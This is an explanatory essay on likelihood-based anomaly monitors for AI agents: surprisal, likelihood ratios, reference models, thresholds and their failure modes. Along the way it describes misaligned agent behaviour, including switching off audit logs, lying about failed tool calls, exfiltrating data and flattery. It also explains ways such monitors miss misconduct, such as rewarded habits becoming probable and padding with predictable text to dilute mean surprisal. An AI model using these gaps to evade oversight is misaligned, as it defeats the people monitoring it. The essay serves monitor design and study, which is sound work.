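# Model likelihood as an anomaly signal for AI agent behaviour, and how it fails

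## Scoring behaviour by how improbable a model finds it

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations unlike the rest of a dataset. A common method is to fit a probability model to ordinary data, then flag whatever the model assigns a low probability. Researchers have begun to apply this method to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and reading the results. A model trained on acceptable runs can estimate the probability of each new action. A monitor can then stop the least probable runs, or pass them to a human reviewer, in the hope that any misbehaviour is among them.

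### What an agent run consists of

A *trajectory* is the full record of one run. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper on finding errors in trajectories, represents each one as a task instruction followed by triplets of thought, action and observation. The thought is the agent's reasoning text, the action is the command or tool call it issues, and the observation is what the environment returns. For scoring, it is simplest to count the thought as part of the action, since the agent produces both.

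These agents act with some randomness, so we can describe one by its *policy*, a rule that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats a language-model agent's policy as the model's parameters and its actions as mostly text. The model produces this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. For example, a command of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.83 has a probability of about 0.6.

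The same multiplication extends to the whole run. Write $x$ for the task, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation that follows it, and $h_t$ for everything that came before step $t$. Then the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P_{\text{env}}(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

*Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the factorisation in essentially this form; the second product stops one step early because no observation follows the final answer. The terms in $\pi$ describe the agent, while those in $P_{\text{env}}$ describe whatever it interacts with, such as a file system, a website or a customer. Suppose an agent opens a web page that turns out to contain ten paragraphs of Latin. That observation is very improbable, but it shows nothing about the agent's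 conduct except that the agent opened the page, which the action term already counts.

People who train agents by reinforcement learning routinely make this division. The tree-aware method leaves observation tokens out of the quantity it optimises, and *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) assigns them no probability, though both keep them in the history on which later actions depend. The reason is that the environment's behaviour does not depend on the model's parameters, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains. The environment terms therefore cancel when one divides a trajectory's probability under one policy by its probability under another, which matters for monitoring.

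Monitors often don't separate an agent's behaviour from its context. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fine-tuned a model to predict entire conversations, including the user's messages, and scored new conversations with it, so an odd request can raise the score even when the reply is blameless. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) scores simulated logs of office workers one day at a time. Its model has to predict the calendar, the worker's place in the organisation and a set of invented personality traits as well as the worker's activity, and any of these could produce a high score for the day.

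### Likelihood and surprisal

The model whose probabilities do the scoring is the *reference model*. It may be the agent's own model or a different one, so it needs its own letter, $q$. The *likelihood* of an action is the probability $q(a_t \mid h_t)$ that the reference model gives to it (for continuous data, such as a robot's joint angles, the probability density). Products of many small probabilities are awkward to handle, and it is usual to work with the *surprisal* instead:

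$$s_t = -\ln q(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An action with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats. Surprisals add when probabilities multiply, so their sum over a set of data is the negative log likelihood. Statisticians have long called surprisal the log score, but Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, prefer the newer name because it conveys that improbable observations are surprising.

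Take an invented case. An administrator asks an agent to free some disk space on a server, and the agent does four things.

| Action | Likelihood | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| List the largest folders | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Read the clean-up rules | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Delete old temporary files | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Switch off the audit log | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The mean surprisal is 2.12 nats. If the agent had ended by reporting how much space it had freed, an action with a likelihood of 0.6, the mean would have been 0.52, so one action out of four quadrupled the score. The likelihoods of the two runs, 0.00021 and 0.126, differ by a factor of 600.

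Work on language models often reports *perplexity*, the exponential of the mean surprisal per token. If each of the four actions were a single token, the run with the audit log would have a perplexity of 8.3 and the other run 1.7. A perplexity of 8.3 means the run was roughly as hard to predict as a series of choices among eight equally likely options.

Whether a surprisal of 6.91 nats is high depends on how many reasonable options the agent had. The *entropy* of a distribution is the average surprisal of samples drawn from it, so it is the surprisal to expect from an ordinary choice. If the reference model gave the four options at the last step probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, the entropy is 0.90 nats, and 6.91 is far above it. If the last step was instead to name a new file, and the model gave a thousand names equal probability, the entropy would be 6.91 nats and even the most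 ordinary name would have that surprisal.

Another option is to compare two models using a *likelihood ratio*, which is the likelihood of the same data under one model divided by its likelihood under the other. Suppose a second model, trained on agents covering their tracks, gives the same probabilities as the reference model to the first three actions but 0.2 to switching off the log. The trajectory is then 200 times as likely under the second model as under the reference model, which is more informative than knowing only that the reference model finds it improbable. However, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) observe in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that such tests need an explicit alternative distribution, which may be hard to supply.

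### From a score to an alarm

A score becomes an alarm when someone chooses a threshold. The usual procedure uses acceptable behaviour only. Collect acceptable trajectories that the reference model did not train on, score them, and put the threshold where a small chosen share of them, say 1%, lies above it. That share is the *false positive rate*: the proportion of acceptable trajectories that the monitor flags. *Recall* is the proportion of the trajectories one wants to catch that it flags at the same threshold. Feng and colleagues do exactly this at 1%, with a test set of 2,160 safe conversations, so about 22 of those conversations sit above the line. (Hyndman and Frazier convert each surprisal into the probability of one at least as large, which puts the threshold directly on the false positive scale.)

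Hyndman and Frazier suggest using enough acceptable trajectories that at least ten should fall beyond the threshold, which means 1,000 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 10,000 for 0.1%. Even then the relative standard error is about 30%, so a nominal 1% may well be 0.7% or 1.3%. The rate holds only while new acceptable trajectories come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold. If the administrators start giving the agent a new sort of task, the rate can no longer be relied on.

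The standard measure that does not depend on any one threshold is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC of perplexity varies widely with the material. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses a small language model trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and tests how well perplexity distinguishes other text from the Pile. The AUROC is 0.99 for text from Twitter and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, for a set of reports.

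A monitor with a high AUROC can also be useless. Suppose 10% of acceptable trajectories score higher than every misaligned one, and the other 90% score lower than every misaligned one. The AUROC is 0.9, but a threshold that flags 1% of acceptable trajectories catches no misaligned ones. A monitor with many users has to run at a low false positive rate, so recall at that rate is more informative than AUROC.

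### Unusual, unfamiliar, misaligned

Writers on the subject use several words for strangeness almost interchangeably, and the argument for likelihood monitoring depends on keeping them apart.

Data are *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, when they come from a different distribution than the one the reference model trained on. An *anomaly* is an observation that a stated score marks as unusual, whether or not it is OOD. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace interest in the idea to a 1969 definition of an outlier as a sample that appears to "deviate markedly" from the others, and they reasonably complain that "markedly" needs a number. A threshold on surprisal supplies that number, but if it is set to flag 1% of familiar trajectories, one in a hundred of them will be an anomaly by construction. Conversely,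 OOD data may score as ordinary, as most of the reports in the AP-OOD test presumably did.

*Misaligned behaviour* is behaviour that pursues or serves something the agent's principals (the people or organisations it acts for) did not sanction. Feng and colleagues' examples include an assistant that tells a user a function call succeeded when it had returned an error, and another that sends a user's data to third parties and conceals it. The definition does not depend on frequency, so an assistant that flatters every user in every conversation is misaligned even though flattery is normal behaviour for it.

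So a high surprisal does not establish misconduct. The insider-threat paper notes that a higher value of its own score means the model predicts the text less well, and that the definition does not include malicious intent. The audit log in the example might have got its 0.001 because the agent was hiding something, or equally because none of the servers in the training data had an audit log.

### Where the method comes from

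The early uses involved a weaker claim than that. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) asked whether industrial users could rely on a neural network in routine service. Inputs very different from the training data were a likely source of errors, so he developed a quantitative measure of novelty and tested it on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Nalisnick and colleagues place his approach among those that set a one-sided threshold on a density and treat any input below it as foreign. (They argue against a one-sided threshold because nearly all samples fall in a "typical set", which need not contain the most probable points.) Bishop used novelty only to infer that the network's output might be unreliable, not to judge whatever had produced the input.

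*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) brought the method closer to behaviour by applying it to system logs. It treated the log of a running computer system as a language, with each type of log message as a word, and trained a recurrent neural network on logs of normal operation to predict the next message type from the last ten. In the standard setting, the program accepts a message if its type is among the nine most probable and flags it otherwise. Because the rule sets no threshold on the likelihood itself, eight other types still pass when one has a probability of 0.99, however improbable they are. On the log of a large distributed file system, after training on 4,855 normal sessions, DeepLog flagged 833 of 553,366 normal sessions (a false positive rate of 0.15%) and missed 619 of 15,200 abnormal ones (a recall of 96%).

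Language models have since taken over much of this work. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) counts 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply pretrained language models to software logs, with anomaly detection one of the two largest topics. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses raw probability, computing the perplexity of each log entry given the earlier entries and treating the entry as part of an attack if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. The same method could be applied to an agent's trajectory with little technical change, since a trajectory is also a log. But it relies on a larger inference than the earlier work did, because improbability is now taken as a sign that somebody may be doing something wrong, rather than as a reason not to trust the network on that input.

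This approach has always been attractive because nobody has to supply examples of the anomalies it is meant to detect. Du and colleagues compare their system with an earlier one trained on both normal and abnormal logs. They object that abnormal entries are hard to obtain and that such a system may miss kinds of anomaly absent from its training data. The same objections apply to *guard models*, which are trained on labelled examples to classify a conversation or action as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues describe the difference as asking "is this something I've seen before?" rather than "is this safe?" Not needing examples is a serious advantage for monitoring agents, because the misbehaviour that worries people most is the kind nobody has recorded yet. The method still requires some labelling, because someone has to vouch for the behaviour on which the reference model trains.

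### The argument for likelihood monitoring

Put as an argument, the case for flagging improbable trajectories has four premises.

1. The reference model represents acceptable behaviour.
2. Behaviour unlike what the reference model learned gets a low likelihood.
3. Misaligned behaviour is unlike what the reference model learned.
4. Acceptable behaviour seldom is, so people can act on the alarms.

If misaligned behaviour is unfamiliar to a model, and the model assigns unfamiliar behaviour a low likelihood, then a threshold on likelihood will catch it. The threshold must also leave most ordinary behaviour unflagged, since a monitor that flags every trajectory has perfect recall.

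Both claims about what is unfamiliar depend on the reference model representing acceptable behaviour. If the training data include some misaligned runs, the model learns those too, and similar runs will look normal. Salehi and colleagues report that research on "novelty detection" officially assumes a clean training set while "anomaly detection" allows for contamination, though in practice people use the terms interchangeably. If the training data cover only a narrow range of acceptable work, other acceptable work will look unfamiliar.

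Published versions tend to combine the middle two premises. The key assumption of *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* is that attack logs differ from normal logs in vocabulary, syntax and the sequence of entries, and that a model of normal logs will therefore probably give them lower probabilities. This joins a claim about attackers to a claim about language models, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The claim about attackers is also much less obvious when applied to misaligned agents. An intruder may well have to issue commands that the staff never use. In an example from Feng and colleagues, however, an assistant says that a task has been added to the user's list after the function call has failed. That sentence would be true and ordinary in most other conversations, and only the error message a line earlier makes it a lie.

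An early experiment cast doubt on the claim that acceptable behaviour is seldom unfamiliar. Du and colleagues ran DeepLog on the log of a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, in which many types of message appear only during certain periods. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, the program caught every anomaly but also flagged 40.1% of normal entries, so about five alarms in six were false. Ten times as much training data reduced the share of normal entries flagged only to 38.2%. The two rates fell to 1.7% and 1.1% when the experimenters assumed that a user would report each false alarm and let the program learn from the reports. Feng and colleagues, who grant that unusual conversations are not always unsafe, likewise propose adding harmless anomalies to the training data once developers have checked them. In both cases, a person has to check each alarm before the model can learn that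 the new behaviour is acceptable.

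## Which model should do the predicting

The argument's first premise is that the reference model represents acceptable behaviour. The four obvious candidates for this model are the agent's own policy, its *base model* (the model before the training that made it this agent), a model fitted to trajectories that people have approved, and a separate policy that people trust for other reasons. Only the model fitted to approved trajectories is built to represent acceptable behaviour, and the others are attractive largely because they already exist.

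An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more probable, has given the server agent two new habits. It switches off the audit log because logging slows the clean-up, and it checks free space after every deletion, which the administrators like. The table gives the surprisal of each habit in nats.

| Reference model | Switch off the audit log | Check the free space |
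|---|---|---|
| The agent's own policy | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Its base model | 6.91 | 4.61 |
| A model fitted to approved runs | 6.91 | 0.36 |
| A separate trusted policy | 6.91 | 3.00 |

Both habits have low surprisal under the agent's own policy and high surprisal under the base model and the trusted policy. The model fitted to approved runs distinguishes between them, but only because someone excluded runs with the log switched off when choosing its training data.

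### The agent's own policy

An agent computes the probability of each token as it writes, so scoring a run with its own policy costs almost nothing. Unfortunately, no other model finds the agent's behaviour so probable. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $q$ for any reference model. The average surprisal of actions drawn from $\pi$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[-\ln q(a)\right] = H(\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q),$$

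where $H$ is the entropy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Any other reference model therefore gives the agent's actions a higher average surprisal than its own policy does. If an agent flatters every user, its own policy predicts flattery.

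Research on detecting machine-written text also supports this. *When Detection Fails* (2025) finds that log-likelihood typically detects text written by a language model best when the scoring model is the one that wrote it. So an agent's own policy is good for testing whether that agent produced a given action. It might reveal commands that an intruder inserted into the session, or something the agent does once in a thousand runs. But it can't reveal a settled habit, because training that instils a bad habit also makes that habit likely under the policy.

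### The base model

The base model has not had the later training, so a comparison with it ought to reveal what that training taught. For one common kind of training the theory is exact. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse reinforcement learning that maximises a reward $r(x)$ minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model $\pi_0$. The best possible policy under that objective is

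$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{\beta} - \ln Z.$$

Up to a constant, then, the log ratio of the trained model to its base is the reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a response with a reward of 1 gains 10 nats over a response with a reward of 0, a factor of about 22,000. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the reward was wise. A reward for concealing an error raises the ratio exactly as much as an equal reward for fixing one. (Real training only approximates the optimum, and Korbak and colleagues add that a learned reward is always a proxy for what people want.)

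In mathematics, the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 16 answers from a base model and 16 from its trained version for each of two competition problems, and computed the perplexity of all the answers under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range of the base model's own answers. Two problems is very few, but *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports the same trend on larger sets of problems. As training proceeded, the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model fell steadily, while the base model's original answers became less probable under the trained model.

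The two results are compatible because training often narrows a model's choices. Suppose a base model picks among three methods with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, giving its choices an average surprisal of 1.04 nats. After training, the model always uses the first method. That choice has a surprisal of only 0.69 nats under the base model, below the old average, but the log ratio has risen from zero to 0.69. A monitor that watches the ratio would therefore detect a change that one flagging high surprisal under the base model would miss.

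The changes can also be very sparse. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of a 32-billion-parameter base model with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning, at every position in the trained models' answers to a mathematics competition. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Even where they differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases.

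Those few positions accounted for the whole improvement. When the experimenters replaced about 5% of the more lightly changed model's tokens with the base model's choices as it wrote (29 tokens per answer on average), its accuracy fell from 25.5% to below 8.3%, roughly where the base model had started. The substituted tokens mostly looked reasonable. So a change in policy that decides the outcome can consist of a few dozen choices, each fairly likely under the base model, and an average over all tokens will largely hide it.

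### Ordinary steps in an unusual run

Agents act over many turns and react to feedback from their environment, so results on single answers may not apply to them. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on whole trajectories. They trained language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on interactive tasks, then scored recorded runs under both the base and trained policies. Their main likelihood results come from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with up to 50 turns per run.

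In the first measurement, which covers single actions, the trained agent's actions had a mean surprisal of 12.20 nats under the base policy, against 10.25 for the base model's own actions. The text describes these as per-token figures, but the formula sums over all the tokens in an action. They are almost certainly totals per action, since 10.25 nats per token would mean a perplexity of about 28,000 on commands that the base model wrote itself. The gap of 1.95 nats is a factor of seven in likelihood, but the two distributions overlap heavily, so one could seldom tell from a single action which model had chosen it.

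The second measurement is a running total. If $r_t$ is everything the model writes at turn $t$, reasoning included, the cumulative log likelihood ratio is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\ln \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(r_t \mid h_t) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(r_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

A positive total means the run is more likely under the trained policy than under the base policy. The total reached about 228 nats on successful runs by the trained agent and 26 nats on successful runs by the base model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the trained agent combines individually plausible steps into trajectories that the base model would almost never produce.

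That conclusion is reasonable, but the 228 is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because a policy's own samples favour that policy on average. The expected total for runs drawn from the trained policy is the KL divergence between the two policies, which is positive if they differ at all, while for runs drawn from the base policy it is zero or negative. Successful base runs nevertheless scored +26. One likely reason is selection, since training rewarded success and base runs that succeed will tend to resemble trained ones. Another may be the sampling procedure, which favoured more probable tokens.

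The totals also grow with length. To control for this, Zhu and colleagues paired base and trained runs on the same task whose token counts differed by no more than 10%. The difference was still 185.9 nats across 193 pairs on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 nats across 283 pairs on a tool-calling benchmark, so length does not explain the gap between the two groups. Length would still be a problem for a monitor that applied one threshold to all runs, because a long run by a slightly changed policy can have a higher total than a short run by a greatly changed one.

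The surprisal of actions covers only the commands, whereas the ratio also covers the reasoning that precedes them. Some unknown part of the 228 nats may therefore come from a change in how the agent wrote out its reasoning rather than from anything it did. The cumulative comparison includes only successful runs, so it doesn't show how the ratio behaves when an agent fails, or when it succeeds by illegitimate means.

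Despite these reservations, the study gives a good reason to monitor whole runs, since the cumulative ratio can reveal a change in policy even when each step looks ordinary. But here an alarm on that ratio would have gone off because the agents had become more competent. The trained agents solved more tasks than their base models, however many attempts both were given. Their advantage was clearest after mistakes. When both models continued from the same faulty state on a programming task, the trained one succeeded 38.5% of the time and the base model 22.9%.

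A disagreement with the base model also doesn't show that the trained agent's step was better. In states drawn equally from both models' runs, the trained agent's next action was better than the base model's in only 46.8% of cases on the programming task and 42.8% on a maze-like navigation task. The ratio measures how far training has moved the agent, whether for better or worse, and telling which requires looking at the run.

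### A model fitted to approved trajectories

Feng and colleagues' monitor and DeepLog both use a model fitted to examples of ordinary behaviour. This choice comes closest to making the first premise true, provided the examples are clean and varied enough. Even then, a model can learn to imitate approved behaviour and still assign bad behaviour a fair amount of probability.

Most such models start from a pretrained language model, and their likelihoods keep many properties of the original. They give short texts higher likelihoods than long ones, for example, whatever either is about. Dividing by the base model's likelihood should remove much of this. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, proposed exactly that score:

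$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}.$$

A high value marks the text as OOD. The justification comes from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that the best test between two known distributions is the ratio of their likelihoods. A monitor knows the familiar distribution, at least approximately, but not the unfamiliar one, so it needs a stand-in. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar text is a random string of characters. Zhang and colleagues use the base model instead, on the grounds that unfamiliar text will usually be meaningful human language of some other kind. (Earlier methods had used other stand-ins, such as a model of background statistics.)

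They fine-tuned language models on one set of text and tested how well the score detected text from another set. The results below are AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests on known topics (CLINC150) | Requests on other topics | 0.821 | 0.917 |
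| Legitimate email (Enron) | Spam email | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

In the first row, likelihood alone is wrong almost every time. Newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences from film reviews, so the unfamiliar sentences nearly always get the higher likelihood. Length lowers the likelihood under both models in much the same way, so the ratio cancels its effect.

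The gain is smaller when the unfamiliar text resembles the familiar text. On the CLINC150 requests, a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones also flags 38% of the familiar ones. Another method, which uses the topic labels of the familiar requests, reaches an AUROC of 0.982 and flags 9% of the familiar ones. Misaligned trajectories are likely to be similarly hard to distinguish from acceptable ones, since both take place on the same servers, with the same tools and in the same style.

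On the text messages, the ratio does worse than plain likelihood because the base model is a poor stand-in. Spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the base model also assigns their messages low likelihood. This may matter for agents, whose trajectories are full of commands, file listings and structured data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the stand-in on examples of spam, the AUROC on text messages rose to 1.000, but the method then loses the advantage of not needing such examples.

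Another of their experiments is closer to an agent's situation. They gave models specialised in mathematics or law questions from other fields and computed the ratio in several ways. The ratio often failed badly when computed on the question alone, with an AUROC of 0.21 for the mathematics model on one set of general questions. They then let the specialised model answer and scored the answer given the question, just as a monitor scores an action given the history. On the same questions, the AUROC was 0.74 for the mathematics model but 0.39 for the law model, and on a set about everyday physical tasks it was 0.0045 for the law model. Scoring the answer without the question was more dependable, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.99 in the main results. A ratio that separates whole documents may therefore not separate actions in context.

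Earlier researchers had tried the same ratio with GPT-2, a much smaller model, and found it weaker than a competing method. Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists the ratio among the standard approaches to OOD detection with language models. It also describes a study in which language models detected OOD text without fine-tuning and did better once fine-tuned on familiar text.

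More recent work uses the comparison to audit a model rather than to flag runs. In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues run a base model and its fine-tuned version over general web text and record which tokens the fine-tuning has made more probable. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes assigns higher probability to tokens such as "cake" and "culinary" even in unrelated passages. In models that researchers had trained to have hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. However, such methods may seem more effective than they are when the fine-tuning covers one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which compares the models' internal activations rather than their probabilities, warns that ordinary training on varied data would leave much weaker and more scattered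 traces. Kocher and colleagues partly address this by mixing in up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, and their method still finds more relevant tokens than the activation method does.

The meaning of the ratio depends on how the fine-tuned model was trained. If it was fine-tuned on approved trajectories, a run that is much more likely under it than under the base model resembles approved behaviour, which is reassuring. If the fine-tuned model is the agent itself, as in the Terminal-Bench study, a high ratio means only that the run is typical of what training produced. The ratio will be highest for whatever the training rewarded most, including any misconduct.

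### A separate trusted policy

A trusted policy might be an older model that has worked for years without incident, or a weaker one that people consider incapable of elaborate deception. The monitor gives it the same history and measures the probability it assigns to the action the agent took. Unlike a fitted model, it needs no collection of approved runs and can assess situations that nobody has recorded. Its probabilities also don't automatically shift when the agent's behaviour changes, as those of the agent's own policy would.

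The trusted policy's usefulness depends on how it differs from the agent. If it was trained on similar data with similar rewards, it may share the agent's faults, and flattery will then be as likely under the trusted policy as under the agent. If it is much weaker than the agent, it will assign low probability to many good actions because they are beyond its ability. The Terminal-Bench study gives some idea of this second problem, since each of its base models is in effect a weaker policy scoring a stronger one. Under the base models, single actions by the stronger agent were only slightly unusual, but whole runs were extremely unusual.

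Differences in style are also likely to add to the score. In *When Detection Fails*, log-likelihood worked best when the same model wrote and scored the text, so a text's likelihood depends partly on who wrote it. Two honest agents may phrase a command differently, explain themselves at different lengths, or prefer different tools for the same job. Each difference raises the surprisal a little, and over fifty turns the total may exceed what a single serious lapse would add. Before setting a threshold, people would have to measure how much surprisal the trusted policy assigns to acceptable runs by this agent, so they would again need approved runs.

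### Access, and baselines that expire

Not everyone can use all four models. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes that token probabilities are not always available, especially for proprietary models. A company that rents an agent from a developer may see only the agent's text, so it cannot score runs with the agent's own policy, and it may also have no access to the base model. It can still fit an open model to approved trajectories, or use an open model as the trusted policy, because both need only the text of the run. Comparing two models token by token also requires that both divide text into tokens in the same way, as Kocher and colleagues point out for their method.

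A reference model and its threshold can also go out of date, and detectors of machine-written text show that a small change in the material can be enough. *DetectRL-X* (2026) reports a mean log-likelihood of −2.44 for human academic writing, −2.08 for human writing from the web, and about −1.90 for machine-written text. A threshold halfway between the academic and machine-written averages would be −2.17, and the average human web page would be classed as machine-written. An agent that moves from one department's files to another's might produce a similar shift with no change in its conduct.

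Changes of tools are probably more disruptive. If administrators replace one backup program with another, the new program's name appears in every run, and a model fitted to last month's trajectories will assign it a low probability each time. Some changes to the agent itself matter more than others. The Qwen Pilot Team found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, shifted the probabilities at many more token positions than reinforcement learning did. A baseline fitted to the old agent's runs would presumably become outdated sooner after supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the baseline might seem to still fit well because most tokens would look as they did before, even though the few that differed could have changed what the agent achieves.

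The obvious remedy is to refit the reference model and reset the threshold after every substantial change. Under Hyndman and Frazier's rule, each reset then requires about 1,000 newly approved trajectories for a 1% false positive rate, separate from those used to refit the model. Refitting automatically on the agent's latest runs would take much less work, but without a fresh review, the reference model learns whatever the agent has recently started doing, and after enough updates it approximates the agent's policy.

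## Turning token probabilities into a score for a whole trajectory

A reference model assigns a surprisal to every token, and an agent run may contain thousands of tokens. A monitor has to reduce these surprisals to one number before it can apply a threshold, and the rule it uses affects which kinds of misbehaviour it can detect.

The table scores three hypothetical runs of 5,000 tokens under five rules. In the first, an ordinary run, every token has a surprisal of 0.5 nats. In the second, 20 consecutive tokens have a surprisal of 8 nats each instead, perhaps because the agent issued a short command to which the model assigned low probability. In the third, the 20 high-surprisal tokens are far apart.

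| Rule | Ordinary run | 20 surprising tokens together | 20 surprising tokens far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2,500 | 2,650 | 2,650 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Highest mean of any 100 consecutive tokens | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.58 |
| Mean of the 20 highest tokens | 0.50 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The maximum and the mean of the 20 highest-scoring tokens do well here partly because the ordinary tokens are all alike. Real runs contain unexpected names, numbers and changes of subject, so acceptable runs also score high under both rules.

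### Sums and means

The sum mostly measures length, so a threshold on it will mainly flag long runs. An ordinary run of 5,300 tokens also totals 2,650 nats, so 6% more text raises the score as much as the 20 surprising tokens do. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains that each token has a probability below 1, so every extra token lowers the probability of the whole sequence.

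Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the mean. In the example, the mean rises only from 0.50 to 0.53, and perplexity from 1.65 to 1.70. Whether a monitor can detect this rise depends on how much the mean varies across acceptable runs. If they all had means within 0.01 nats of 0.5, a rise of 0.03 would be obvious. But the mean can also differ greatly between types of material. In the DetectRL-X results, the means for human academic writing and human writing from the web differed by 0.36, twelve times the rise in the example.

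*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also notes that length normalisation, such as taking the mean, removes only some of the length bias. One likely reason is that the model has more context when predicting later tokens, so long runs tend to have lower means. An agent can also lower its mean by writing predictable text. If it followed the 20 surprising tokens with 375 tokens at 0.1 nats each, perhaps by repeating a file it had just read, its mean would return to exactly 0.50.

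Averaging probabilities instead of surprisals makes the problem worse. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses the mean token probability over a run as a baseline for predicting whether the agent has succeeded. In a run of 5,000 tokens, no single token can lower this average by more than 0.0002. In the example, the average would fall from 0.607 to 0.604. The paper also describes a stronger baseline, a model fitted to predict success from 48 features that summarise the probabilities, including some from the first and last steps. Fitting this model requires labelled outcomes.

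### When a wrong answer barely changes perplexity

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proves that the mean can show almost no sign of an error. The proof concerns a task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. It assumes a decoder-only Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The model's method of representing token positions must meet a mathematical condition called compactness, which most common methods do. The proof also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token and that no surprisal is infinite.

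Suppose the model can copy a string $\alpha$ at any length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, and let $\beta$ be $\alpha$ with one bit flipped. By an earlier theorem, two inputs of equal length produce nearly the same predictions if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. If the strings are long enough, one flipped bit is a small enough fraction, so the model given $\beta$ writes out $\alpha$ and gets one bit wrong.

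The log-perplexity of the correct answer is its mean surprisal, and only one of its $N$ terms is large. For any margin $\epsilon$, however small, a long enough string gives

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln T(\beta_k \mid \ldots) \;<\; -\ln(1-\gamma)+\epsilon,$$

where $T$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct bit. If the model copies $\alpha$ with certainty, $\gamma$ is zero and the log-perplexity of $\beta$ approaches zero as the string grows, although the model never copies $\beta$ correctly. For example, if the wrong bit has a surprisal of 10 nats and the others almost none, the log-perplexity is 0.1 for 100 bits and 0.001 for 10,000.

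Veličković and colleagues tested this with strings of all 0s and strings of 0s ending in a 1. They used a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits, and Google's general language model Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the log-perplexities of the two kinds of string converged, while the probability of correctly copying the final 1 collapsed. The Gemma results were noisy because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early.

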